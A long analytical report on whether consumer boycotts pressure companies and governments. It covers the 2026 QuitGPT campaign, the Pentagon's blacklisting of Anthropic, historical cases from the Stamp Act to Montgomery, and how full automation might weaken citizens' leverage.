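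In September 2025, Disney could also give its critics what they wanted. Its network ABC had suspended Jimmy Kimmel's talk show over remarks he made after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed. Viewers urged each other to cancel Disney+, and ABC brought the show back within a week. Cancellations are costly for a high-margin business like streaming. But performers and their unions also protested, so the case does not show what the cancellations could have achieved alone.

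A company whose boycotters make opposite demands cannot satisfy one group without provoking the other. The American retailer Target was in this position. *Do Consumer Boycotts Work?* (Jost, 2026) describes a conservative boycott over its Pride Month collection in 2023 and a boycott from the other side after it cut back its diversity policies in early 2025. Sales suffered both times. Jost reports stronger results in the first quarter of 2026, though the University of Iowa said in July that Target had not recovered from its losses. Neither account separates the effect of the boycotts from that of Target's other problems.

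Boycotts sometimes target companies that have no control over what angered people. In early 2006, shoppers in Saudi Arabia boycotted Danish dairy products because a Danish newspaper had published cartoons of Muhammad. The dairy company Arla lost most of its sales there and publicly distanced itself from the cartoons, but it could not make the newspaper apologise.

French winemakers had the same problem in 2003, when Americans boycotted their wine over France's opposition to the Iraq War. Economists disagree about whether they lost sales. Conway and Boxell cite Chavis and Leslie among those who found that consumers responded to such disputes, and Ashenfelter and colleagues among those who found no response. The higher estimate is that wine sales were 26% lower at the peak of the boycott and 13% lower over six months. The opposing view is that the boycott had no effect once you account for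 French wine's already declining popularity and the usual drop in sales after the holidays.

### The boycotts that nobody counts

Famous boycotts make the tactic look more effective than it is because people remember the ones that worked. King's sample is better than a list of famous cases, but it includes only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. Suppose activists called 1,000 boycotts in those years, newspapers reported 133 of them, and a quarter of those 133 succeeded. If all the unreported ones failed, the overall success rate would be about 3%.

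King argues that leaving out unreported boycotts makes his estimates of publicity's effect conservative. That may be right, but it does not help estimate how often boycotts succeed. Activists may also choose targets that look ready to give in, and reporters may prefer boycotts that seem to be going well. Either would make publicity look more powerful than it is.

Counts of boycotts also miss successes in which a company changes its policy after a private threat, which Innes's model predicts will sometimes happen. The number of such cases is unknown, so King's figures cannot be treated as either a maximum or a minimum for what customers can achieve.

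Recent boycotts may also be less effective than those of the 1990s. King said in 2017 that he had never seen so many announced in such a short time, and suggested that companies might do better to wait until the public lost interest. Danye Wang, who worked on the study of shop visits, gives the same advice. Newer collections of cases do not establish whether boycotts have become less effective. Graphika (2026), a company that analyses social media, examined 30 campaigns against US companies between June 2025 and March 2026, but did not try to include every campaign.

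### What the costly boycotts have in common

Easy substitutes and a lack of alternative buyers recur in the boycotts that did the most damage.

| Boycott | Could customers switch easily? | Did other buyers make up the loss? | What did the company do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage cheese, 2011 | Yes, to other cheeses | No | Cut its prices |
| Goya, 2020 | For beans, but less so for seasonings | Yes, for about three weeks | Made no known concession |
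| Bud Light, from 2023 | Yes, to similar beers | No, though its owner gained from another brand | Changed its marketing |
| Tesla, to 2025 | Yes, to other electric and hybrid cars | No | Its chief executive left the government, perhaps for other reasons |

Boycotts are less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power. Egorov argued this, and Yakov Bart, a marketing professor at Northeastern University, makes the same point in *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023). Most of the boycotts that cost companies large sales asked people only to buy something similar instead.

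Heavy sales losses did not reliably lead companies to make concessions. Tesla lost more sales than any other company discussed here, while Disney lost few or no sales in 1997 and gave its critics most of what they wanted. The successful demands were specific, affordable and within the company's power to grant. Demanding that a single firm deliver higher taxes on AI companies or a permanent basic income would meet none of these conditions.

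The power that publicity gives citizens depends partly on their spending. King explains that a company needs a good image to keep its employees, distributors and suppliers, and to protect itself from regulation. Investors worry about a company's image mainly because it affects future profits. Under full automation, a company would have no employees to keep, and if it sold mostly to the state or to other firms, bad publicity among ordinary shoppers would threaten much less of its revenue. Its main reason to fear the public would then be that voters could demand regulation.

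## Do customers still count when a company can sell to the state or to other firms?

Three disputes from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much influence household customers lose when a company can earn its money elsewhere, though three cases are too few to establish a general rule. OpenAI kept a military contract despite a large boycott. Avelo Airlines stopped flying deportees while campaigners were boycotting it, but gave other reasons. OpenAI's rival Anthropic refused the US military's terms and lost the military as a customer. It is not clear that lost household sales changed a company's decision in any of the three cases.

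### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel OpenAI's chatbot, began over political donations. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting President Trump. The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, had used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. OpenAI replied that its employees donate as individuals and that the company gives nothing to such funds.

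QuitGPT's organisers asked people to give up only one chatbot, which is easy when several rivals offer much the same thing. Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign in February 2026 against Amazon, Apple, Google and others, endorsed QuitGPT and repeated its team's view that the most effective boycotts had been narrow and easy.

At the end of February, a contract to put OpenAI's models on the US Department of Defense's classified networks brought the campaign far more attention. OpenAI agreed to it hours after the department blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported that by 2 March QuitGPT was claiming 1.5 million people had taken action. QuitGPT soon raised that figure to 2.5 million.

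Those totals do not count cancellations, and OpenAI has not published that number. TechRounder traced the larger one to QuitGPT's website, which called it an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and app usage data. In June, Everything-PR put the number of people who had pledged to cancel at 700,000. That is closer to a measure of lost sales, although some of them may not have kept their pledge.

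The best independent evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*, Americans' uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295% on 28 February, against a usual daily figure of 9%. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash* reports that downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. But deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and most ChatGPT users don't have one.

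The reaction may have outlasted that weekend. Feedbagel's news digest *"QuitGPT" Boycott Movement Gains Momentum* carries a report that uninstalls were 132% higher in April than a year earlier and 413% higher in May. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because many more people had the app. ChatGPT also kept growing, from more than 900 million weekly users at the time of the Pentagon deal, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, to more than 1 billion by August, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies.

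### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI kept the contract but amended it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and within days he announced a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. He said agencies such as the NSA would get no access unless the contract changed, according to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*. In June, Everything-PR still described OpenAI's agreements with the department as covering "any lawful purpose".

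Lost revenue is unlikely to explain the amendment, because the amendment came too soon. Someone who cancels a monthly subscription has usually paid until the end of the month, so OpenAI had lost little money by then. But the company could see the cancellations and may have feared more.

OpenAI's staff were also pressuring the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, and a good AI researcher is much harder to replace than a subscriber. Like the concessions Disney and Toyota made to their critics, OpenAI's was specific and easy to make, which suggests that bad publicity could have produced it without any fall in sales.

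Even a complete victory over OpenAI might not have achieved what many boycotters wanted, because they objected to the military use of AI and the military has other suppliers. QuitGPT recommended Google's Gemini among the replacements, but Feedbagel lists a report on Google's own Pentagon AI contract. To keep AI out of military networks, customers would have to press every capable supplier at once, including some that sell little to households.

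### Avelo's deportation flights

Avelo, an American low-cost airline, announced in April 2025 that it would fly deportees for the Department of Homeland Security. The flights began in May from a base in Mesa, Arizona. Avelo did not disclose what the work paid. Its chief executive, Andrew Levy, acknowledged that the subject was sensitive but said the flights would give Avelo the stability to expand its passenger service and protect more than 1,100 jobs.

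Opponents protested at airports, and tens of thousands signed a petition pledging not to fly Avelo. The airline looked like a good target because ordinary travellers bought most of its tickets. An airline also loses nearly the whole fare when a seat stays empty, because the flight costs almost as much to run without that passenger.

In January 2026, Avelo announced that it would close the Mesa base and end the deportation flights that month. It said the programme had not brought in enough consistent and predictable revenue to justify its costs and complexity. Campaigners claimed a victory, and they may have contributed, but Avelo was making wider cuts at the time, and it is impossible to tell how much the boycott mattered without figures for the bookings it lost the company. If Avelo's explanation is true, the case illustrates that an alternative buyer protects a company from a boycott only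 if it buys enough, and regularly.

For bigger companies, a government contract is often too small to replace household customers. Resist and Unsubscribe lists ICE contracts worth $90 million for the telecoms company AT&T and $2.3 million for the delivery company FedEx. Both companies take in tens of billions of dollars a year, so giving up the contracts would lose them almost no revenue. But refusing a government can hurt a company in other ways, as it did Anthropic.

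### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2025, the Department of Defense awarded OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In response, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026.

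The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did much more than refuse to buy from Anthropic. askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that he acted under two supply-chain laws. A designation under these laws restricts what military contractors can use as well as what the department buys. Hegseth could order other companies to join his boycott, while QuitGPT had to persuade people one at a time. Fortune warned that the outcome could put billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue at risk, according to the website anintent.

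On 27 August, a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the government and ordered the Pentagon to withdraw it (The Information, 2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the ruling ended that case. But *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, still listed the legal fight as a current risk. This is probably because Anthropic had challenged the use of the two laws in separate courts.

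Anthropic did not give in, and it could afford not to. By Sacra's figures, its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. The military contract, at its maximum value, was worth about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The state's boycott failed, as household boycotts often do, because the target had plenty of other buyers. The state's legal powers were a greater threat than its spending, and a court had to limit them.

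### How few households pay for AI

AI companies have enormous numbers of users, but few of them pay. In April 2026, 2.9% of American consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, according to *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which used records of 114 billion card payments. The share was 2.4% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, and some people paid for more than one service. People earning over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000.

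The records leave out free users and business accounts. The economists also counted a consumer only in months with at least 20 transactions, to be fairly sure of seeing the person's main card. This cut the sample from 174 million people to 82 million (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The records may also miss subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores, so the true share could be higher (Faisal, 2026, *Harvard Study*). But other estimates are similar. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) puts the share at 3% of households, and CBS News cites PNC bank data that suggest about 2%.

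Subscribers leave quickly even when nobody asks them to. Faisal gives the study's figures for first-time subscribers:

| Still paying after | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% |

In the same data, about 70% of Netflix and Spotify subscribers stayed for a year. PNC's analysts view AI subscriptions more favorably. They found that the average one lasts seven months, which they read as a sign that people keep finding value in the services.

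When customers leave easily, a boycott is easier to join but harder to notice. Egan and colleagues find that consumers increasingly treat the chatbots as substitutes for one another, and estimate that a 10% price rise would cut demand by 46%. People who would leave to save $2 a month can also leave over a military contract without giving up much. But OpenAI already loses more than half of its new subscribers within a year, so a boycott has to be large to stand out from ordinary departures.

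The same turnover makes it hard to tell whether boycotters moved to Claude. Anthropic's share of paying consumers tripled between January and April 2026, the months of QuitGPT and the Pentagon dispute. Faisal links the rise to a new model, Claude 4.6. Anthropic had also run a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of ads. Any of these could have attracted subscribers, and card records do not show why people subscribed.

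Free users have less to withhold because they pay nothing. Serving them also uses computing power, so a company might even save money when they leave. Advertising is changing this at OpenAI, which has begun testing it in the free version of ChatGPT. Consumers also supply data. Egan and colleagues point out that AI companies generally do not train on business customers' data, so households may matter more to future models than their payments suggest.

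### Where the money comes from

OpenAI still gets most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions, but their share fell from about 75% in 2024 to 60% at the beginning of 2026, according to Egan and colleagues. At Anthropic, consumers have supplied about 20% of revenue. PitchBook (2026) similarly put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June. None of these figures separates governments from other large buyers.

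Anthropic's five largest customers provide about 25% of its revenue, more than all of its household customers combined. Sacra reports that 11,900 large customers accounted for 74% of revenue in the year to September, and about 40 million smaller ones, including small businesses, accounted for the other 26%. That is roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one, so losing one average large customer reduces Anthropic's revenue as much as losing about 9,500 small ones.

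Large customers can also leave easily. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, often without a long-term commitment. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on AI models to OpenAI when Anthropic launched a product for lawyers. Businesses therefore have the leverage that boycotters want, but they use it to protect their own interests.

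### What a boycott could cost OpenAI

QuitGPT could put little financial pressure on OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 as $13.07 billion. If households supplied 60% of that, R in the loss formula was about $650 million a month. If all 700,000 people who pledged to cancel had been paying the usual $20 a month and went through with it, they would have withheld $14 million a month, so w would be about 2%.

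OpenAI does not publish its margin on a subscription, so the 60% used in the table below is an assumption. The last column is calculated as if other customers buy, at the same price, half of the computing power that departing subscribers free up.

| Who cancels | Sales withheld per month | Lost profit with no alternative buyer | Lost profit if others buy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 subscribers | $14 million | $8.4 million | $4.2 million |
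| 2.5 million subscribers | $50 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| Every paying household | $650 million | $390 million | $195 million |

OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 averaged $1.7 billion a month. The kept pledges would have increased it by less than half a per cent.

The bottom row understates the danger to OpenAI. A company with losses of that size has to keep raising money, and investors would not ignore it losing 60% of its revenue. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still active in June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. A boycott that slowed subscriber growth just before a share sale could cost the company more than the lost subscription revenue.

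Anthropic could probably survive the loss of every household customer. If households accounted for a fifth of its revenue in both quarters, they paid it about $2.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its sales to everyone else grew by about $4.3 billion in the third.

The cost of losing those households would depend on whether Anthropic had another use for its computing power. Franzen notes that some of its contracts require it to pay for years, even for capacity it does not use. If nobody else wanted that capacity, the company would save almost nothing when a customer left, and m would be close to 1. In 2026, however, Anthropic was short of computing power. It had asked cloud companies for more than they would supply, and Sacra reports that $5 billion of expensive short-term computing was the main reason its margin fell in the third quarter. With fewer household users, it could have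 rented less short-term computing or served more businesses. A consumer boycott would therefore seriously damage Anthropic only if demand from businesses weakened too.

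## When have boycotts changed what governments do?

Governments have given in during several famous boycotts, but seldom because the state was losing much money. Most of the pressure came through exporters, shopkeepers, judges or crowds that a ruler feared.

A boycott pressures a state directly when the state itself loses something, such as tax on the purchases people stop making. The pressure is indirect when the loss falls on someone else who can influence the government. If people refuse to buy $100 of goods taxed at 10%, the sellers lose $100 in sales and the state loses $10, so the sellers usually have more reason to complain. Attempts at direct pressure are rarer, but opponents of Myanmar's 2021 coup tried it by refusing to pay the state for electricity.

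### Exporters with influence in Parliament

In 1765 the British Parliament passed the Stamp Act, which taxed the paper that American colonists used for newspapers, contracts and court documents. In October about 200 New York merchants agreed to order nothing more from Britain until Parliament repealed the act, and merchants in Philadelphia and Boston soon made similar agreements. A few hundred importers could stop most of a colony's orders, so it was easier to detect and punish free riders than in a boycott by ordinary shoppers.

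The colonists had no votes in Parliament, but their suppliers had influence there. London merchants wrote to some thirty British towns asking for support, and more than twenty sent petitions. The merchants warned that Americans owed British firms over £4 million and might not pay. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in March 1766, less than five months after the New York boycott agreement.

The merchants acted more out of fear than in response to actual losses. England's exports to the thirteen colonies fell by only 7% between 1765 and 1766, from £1.94 million to £1.80 million. The tax also faced other obstacles. Crowds had forced most of the officials meant to sell the stamped paper to resign, and the ministers who had introduced the tax had lost office.

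The next American boycott cost exporters far more but achieved less. In 1767 Parliament put duties on the tea, glass, paper, lead and paint that the colonies imported. Most colonial ports joined new agreements not to import, and in 1769 English exports to the colonies fell by about £820,000, or 38%, to £1.34 million. That fall was roughly twenty times the £40,000 or so a year that Charles Townshend, the minister behind the duties, had expected them to raise, so nearly all the pressure on the government came through exporters' lost sales rather than lost duties.

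By then, many exporters had other customers because demand from continental Europe was strong, and merchants petitioned Parliament much less urgently than in 1766. In April 1770 Parliament dropped four of the five duties, which ministers already disliked because they made British manufactures more expensive. It kept the duty on tea, which raised the most money. New York's merchants began ordering again in July, and the boycott collapsed.

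### Indian boycotts of British cloth

Sellers who lose money to a boycott do not always ask the government for what the boycotters want. Indian nationalists boycotted British cloth in Bengal from 1905 to protest against the division of the province, and Gandhi's Congress movement boycotted it across India in the early 1920s and again from 1930. India's imports of British cotton cloth fell by 58%, from 1,248 million yards in 1929–30 to 523 million in 1930–31. The boycott was only partly responsible, because the Depression had made Indians poorer, India had raised its tariffs, and Japanese mills were selling cheaper cloth.

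Lancashire's cotton manufacturers lobbied the British government mainly for lower Indian tariffs. Many had a reason to oppose Indian self-government, since an independent India could raise tariffs further. Indian mill owners sold more cloth because of the boycott and helped pay for the Congress movement.

In March 1931 Gandhi reached an agreement with the viceroy, Lord Irwin. The government released most of its political prisoners and allowed peaceful picketing, and Congress agreed to stop using the boycott of British goods as a political weapon. Irwin clearly wanted the boycott to end, but he also wanted to end the wider campaign of breaking the salt laws, refusing to pay taxes and filling the jails. He did not concede self-government, and mass arrests resumed in January 1932. India became independent in 1947, after a world war that had left Britain deeply in debt, so only a small and uncertain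 part of that outcome can be attributed to the cloth boycotts. The effect of the Bengal boycott is equally hard to judge, because Britain reversed the division of the province in 1911, years after that boycott had faded.

### White shopkeepers in South Africa

In July 1985 Black residents of Port Elizabeth stopped buying from white-owned shops. They wanted the army to leave their townships, the government to release detained activists, and the city to open its public facilities to everyone. Similar boycotts spread to other towns. Shopkeepers reported losing between about a third and nearly all of their trade.

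Unlike black South Africans, the shopkeepers could vote for the national government. Local business leaders negotiated with the organisers and pressed the authorities to make concessions. Late in the year the authorities released detained leaders of the Port Elizabeth boycott, and the organisers suspended it. White traders also helped settle local grievances in some smaller towns.

The boycott resumed in 1986, and this time the national government crushed it. In June the government declared a nationwide state of emergency, made it an offence to urge people to join a boycott, and detained about 26,000 people within a year. The shopkeepers had been useful allies for demands that a local official could grant, but they could not make the government give up white rule.

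The boycotts may still have helped to end apartheid in the longer run. Erica Chenoweth notes in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that many white business owners began to voice support for the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. It is impossible to say how much the boycotts themselves changed the owners' minds. Foreign banks had also begun refusing to renew South Africa's loans in the summer of 1985. The government opened negotiations in 1990.

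### A ruler who feared a revolt

The Iranian tobacco protest succeeded faster and more completely. In 1890 Naser al-Din Shah sold a British officer, Gerald Talbot, a fifty-year monopoly on buying, selling and exporting Iranian tobacco. Talbot's company was to pay £15,000 a year and a quarter of its profits. Tobacco merchants, who would have lost their business to the company, joined with clerics to organise protests in several cities in 1891.

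In December a religious ruling circulated in the name of Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the most senior Shia cleric. It declared that using tobacco amounted to war against the Hidden Imam, the messianic figure whose return Shia Muslims await. People stopped smoking across the country, reportedly even in the Shah's own household. The ruling removed much of the temptation to free ride, because a believer who smoked in secret would still be sinning.

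The Shah cancelled the monopoly on sales inside Iran within weeks. In January 1892, after soldiers fired on a crowd outside his palace in Tehran, he cancelled the rest. The boycott lasted less than two months.

The Shah gave in because his authority was at risk, even though it would have been cheaper to wait for people to start smoking again. Cancelling the concession obliged Iran to pay the company £500,000 in compensation, more than 33 years of the fixed annual payment, and the government had to borrow the money from a British-owned bank. But the refusal to smoke had made the company's monopoly worthless and had also shown the Shah that the clerics could direct the whole population. Merchants were closing the bazaars, and he could not be sure that his troops would keep control.

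### The Montgomery bus boycott and the courts

In December 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stopped riding the city's buses after police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat to a white passenger. They had made up about three-quarters of the passengers. The bus company lost 30,000 to 40,000 fares a day, or $3,000 to $4,000 at ten cents a ride. It cut service and raised the fare by half.

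These losses changed the company's position. In April 1956 its parent company, National City Lines, announced that drivers would stop enforcing segregation. The city then obtained a state court order forcing the company to continue enforcing it. The boycotters had won over the company, which was losing money, but the decision was made by the city government, which did not bear those losses.

The city also tried to break the boycott. A grand jury indicted 89 people, including Martin Luther King, under a state law against boycotts. In November a state judge banned the car pool that had taken thousands of boycotters to work.

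In June, federal judges ruled in *Browder v. Gayle* that segregated seating on buses violated the Constitution. Four Black women whom drivers or police had mistreated on the buses had brought the case. The US Supreme Court upheld the ruling in November, and the Montgomery bus boycott ended in December, after 381 days, when the order reached the city.

The women could have brought the same case without a boycott, because it relied on the reasoning of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision against segregated schools. But the boycott's organisers helped fund it, and their lawyers turned to the federal courts only after talks with the city and the company had failed. The boycott also drew national attention to the wider civil rights movement. The boycott had little direct effect on the law, and the company's losses alone would probably not have ended segregation on the buses while the city refused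 to change.

### What a state will pay to resist

A government can decide to bear a loss that no company would accept. The campaign that gave boycotts their name is an example, although it was mainly a refusal to work and to sell. Charles Boycott managed an estate in the west of Ireland for an absent landlord. In September 1880 he tried to evict tenants who were demanding lower rents, and his neighbours shunned him. Labourers left his fields, and local shops refused to serve him.

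In November 1880, about fifty volunteers from the north of Ireland came to bring in Charles Boycott's harvest, and the government sent about a thousand soldiers and police to guard them. The crops were worth about £500, while protecting the harvest cost about £10,000. The value of the crops hardly mattered to the government, which wanted to show that tenants could not drive out a landlord's agent.

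The government could not afford to do the same on every estate. Boycott left Ireland in early December. The next year Parliament gave Irish tenants the right to ask a court to set a fair rent. That concession was a response to unrest and rent refusals across the country, as well as to campaigns like the one against Boycott.

Repressing a boycott can take far fewer resources than guarding a harvest, as Turkey's government found in 2025. In March, police detained Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main rival. The opposition called for a boycott of companies that it linked to the government, and students called for a one-day consumer strike on 2 April, when everyone would buy nothing. Istanbul prosecutors began investigating people who had promoted the boycott, and police detained at least eleven of them, including an actor. Government politicians responded by publicly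 going shopping.

A day's spending is less than 0.3% of a year's, and most people who put off a purchase could make it the next day. Investors did much more damage, selling Turkish assets so quickly after İmamoğlu's detention that the central bank spent tens of billions of dollars of its reserves to support the currency. Neither the boycott nor the sell-off had freed him by the end of the year.

### Was it the buying or the working?

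Strikes and market closures accompanied several of these boycotts. On 1 May 1986, about 1.5 million South African workers stayed at home. In Tehran, bazaar merchants added to the disruption by ceasing to trade. Separating the effects of boycotts from those of strikes and closures requires many more cases, and researchers have looked for them in data on civil resistance, in which unarmed people confront a government through methods such as protests, strikes and boycotts.

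Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win independence. Of these, 325 relied mainly on nonviolent methods. Among the campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they achieved their aim within a year of their peak. Another 16% of the nonviolent campaigns had limited success. These campaigns had much more ambitious demands than repealing a tax, and the figures don't measure how often boycotts work.

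Trade unions seem to improve a campaign's chances. *Striking it Free?* (Butcher, Gray and Mitchell, 2017) found that campaigns joined by national trade unions were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail outright, and more likely to be followed by democracy. Campaigns with many participants were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size was not linked to a lower chance of failure or to democracy afterwards. The paper's explanation is that the state partly depends on the people unions organise, and that unions have local branches that can keep a campaign going. Consumer boycotts can attract large numbers of people but usually lack such branches. However, unions may prefer to join campaigns that are already doing well, which would make them look more effective than they are.

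The kind of worker matters too. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to lead to democracy, and this result held up when they tested other explanations. The evidence for the urban middle classes, who presumably had more money to withhold, was mixed. Their summary of the research, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, suggests that industrial workers were strong because they could coordinate through unions, international labour networks and social democratic parties.

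These advantages do not all come from the power to stop production. *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy* (Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite, 2022) studied 1,426 organisations that took part in resistance to African governments between 1990 and 2015. Countries tended to be more democratic two years later when trade unions, professional associations and religious bodies made up a larger share of the organisations involved. Pinckney and colleagues argue that such groups draw on trust among people who meet regularly at work or worship. They also argue that these groups have a lasting interest in limiting whoever governs, because they seldom expect to govern themselves. Opposition parties had a weaker effect, perhaps because their leaders can lose interest in democracy once in office.

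Religious bodies fit this explanation as well as unions do, although worshippers cannot halt a factory. Some of what made unions effective could therefore survive the end of work, as long as people still had somewhere to meet and organisations they trusted, like the network that spread Shirazi's ruling.

*Hit 'em where it hurts* (Arnesen, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, comes closest to measuring economic pressure directly. Arnesen combined 42 indicators, including strikes, sanctions and damage to property, into a yearly score for how heavily a country's campaigns relied on economic methods. When the score rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between years, the odds of a transition to democracy doubled.

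Transitions are so rare that doubling the odds of one still leaves them low. Arnesen's data cover 442 years of history across 26 countries and include only nine transitions, or about 2% a year, which doubled odds would raise to about 4%. With so few transitions, a handful of different outcomes could change the result a lot. The score also combines refusals to work with refusals to buy, so it supports the general idea of attacking a state's finances but doesn't show that boycotts are effective.

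The German general strike of 1920, which Arnesen describes, is a stronger example of workers' power. Nationalist soldiers seized Berlin on 13 March and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The elected government fled and called a general strike the next day. Workers stopped the economy, officials refused to carry out Kapp's policies, and banks rejected loan orders he had signed. He gave up on 17 March. Kapp was an easy opponent because he had only just seized power and even many industrialists opposed him. But no consumer boycott could have stopped him that fast, because a household can live for four days on what it already has at home.

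General strikes can also put pressure on elected governments. According to Social Europe, a general strike in Spain in March 2012 cut the country's energy use by 16% that day. Social Europe argues that governments give way partly because they fear losing votes. Many voters who are not on strike may also use the public services that the strikers want to protect. The government then faces pressure from both the withheld work and the possible loss of votes, and it cannot easily tell how much it is conceding to each.

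### Why campaigns against governments now win less often

Nonviolent campaigns have become less effective. Chenoweth reports that about 65% succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Campaigns also became smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

Chenoweth blames the movements more than the governments. Organisers have come to rely on demonstrations, which social media makes easy to arrange at short notice, and neglect general strikes and other kinds of noncooperation that do more economic damage. Online organising also makes surveillance easier. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades, and violence gives governments an excuse for repression. If Chenoweth is right, citizens could recover some of their power by organising better.

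*Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a less hopeful explanation. It covers 1900 to 2019, allows the effect of campaigns to change from year to year, and finds that campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants clearly made dictatorships more likely to become democracies only from the early 1980s to about 2014. For most of the twentieth century before the 1980s, mass campaigns had no detectable effect on a country's chances of becoming democratic, although they did make rulers more likely to fall. That second effect has not been reliable since about 2010.

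The decline does not depend on one or two disappointments such as Egypt, because about ten of the failed campaigns since 2010 would have to have succeeded to weaken it substantially. Dahl and colleagues also found that the changes over time do not match changes in the movements' characteristics, their locations or the use of repression. This counts against Chenoweth's explanation, though the study's measures may miss some of what makes a movement well organised. Dahl and colleagues think it more likely that elites have less to gain from reform, and foreign governments do less to encourage it, than around the end of the Cold War. If so, campaigns in those decades succeeded partly because of conditions citizens did not control, and better organisation would not be enough.

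Unions have weakened as well. *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026) examines eleven cases since 2000 in which elected governments undermined democracy. Unions were not central to the resistance in any of them, and in Poland some supported the government. In the United States, union membership has fallen from about 35% of private-sector workers in the mid-twentieth century to under 6%, and strikes have become rarer across rich democracies.

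Unions can still matter in a crisis. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the country's main militant union federation called a general strike within hours and worked with political parties and civic groups to defeat him. But Ahlquist and Ntounias argue that many unions now depend on legal privileges they won when they were stronger, such as the right to bargain for workers who are not members. Union leaders have a reason to accommodate a hostile government because it can take those privileges away. People who lived on transfer income would have the same reason to accommodate a government that could cut off their payments.

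### Which routes would full automation close?

Full automation would affect the routes by which boycotts and other campaigns have reached governments in different ways.

| Who pressed the government | Example | Would the route survive full automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants and exporters | Stamp Act, 1765–66 | Only if they still sold mainly to households and the government still needed their support |
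| Judges | Montgomery, 1956 | Yes, while the government obeyed its courts |
| Voters | Spain's general strike, 2012 | Yes, while elections could remove the government |
| Clerics and other trusted leaders | Iran, 1891–92 | Yes, if people could still organise despite surveillance |
| Workers on strike | Germany, 1920 | No |
| Soldiers and police who disobey orders | Serbia, 2000 | No, once machines kept order |

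The loss of strikes would also weaken some of the other routes. Governments have often faced boycotts and strikes together, and a minister who knew the economy would keep running could take longer to respond to angry shopkeepers. Factories have also been places where people get to know and trust each other. Peace Science Digest, which summarises academic research for activists and journalists, reports that nonviolent campaigns are more likely in countries with more manufacturing, and attributes this to the social networks that factories create. Without shared workplaces, people would have to build those networks elsewhere before they could organise a boycott.

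Automated policing could matter even more than automated production. According to Chenoweth, large movements often win when the people a government relies on stop cooperating, as Serbian security forces did in 2000 when they refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. The Shah had to worry about his soldiers' loyalty, but machines that obeyed their owner would have no religious or family ties to the crowd. Machines would also make it cheaper to withstand a boycott. Most of the £10,000 spent on Captain Boycott's harvest went on protecting human workers, and machines could have done the work without an escort of a thousand men.

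Winning through courts or elections is not really bargaining by withholding consumption. Montgomery's boycotters needed judges whom the city would obey, which a boycott could not provide. Spending itself has put pressure on governments mainly through merchants. This worked best when merchants had few other customers and the government needed their goodwill, as in 1766. It worked much less well in 1769, when exporters found buyers in Europe. If the largest companies in an automated economy sold mostly to each other or to the state, they would have little reason to lobby for boycotting households.

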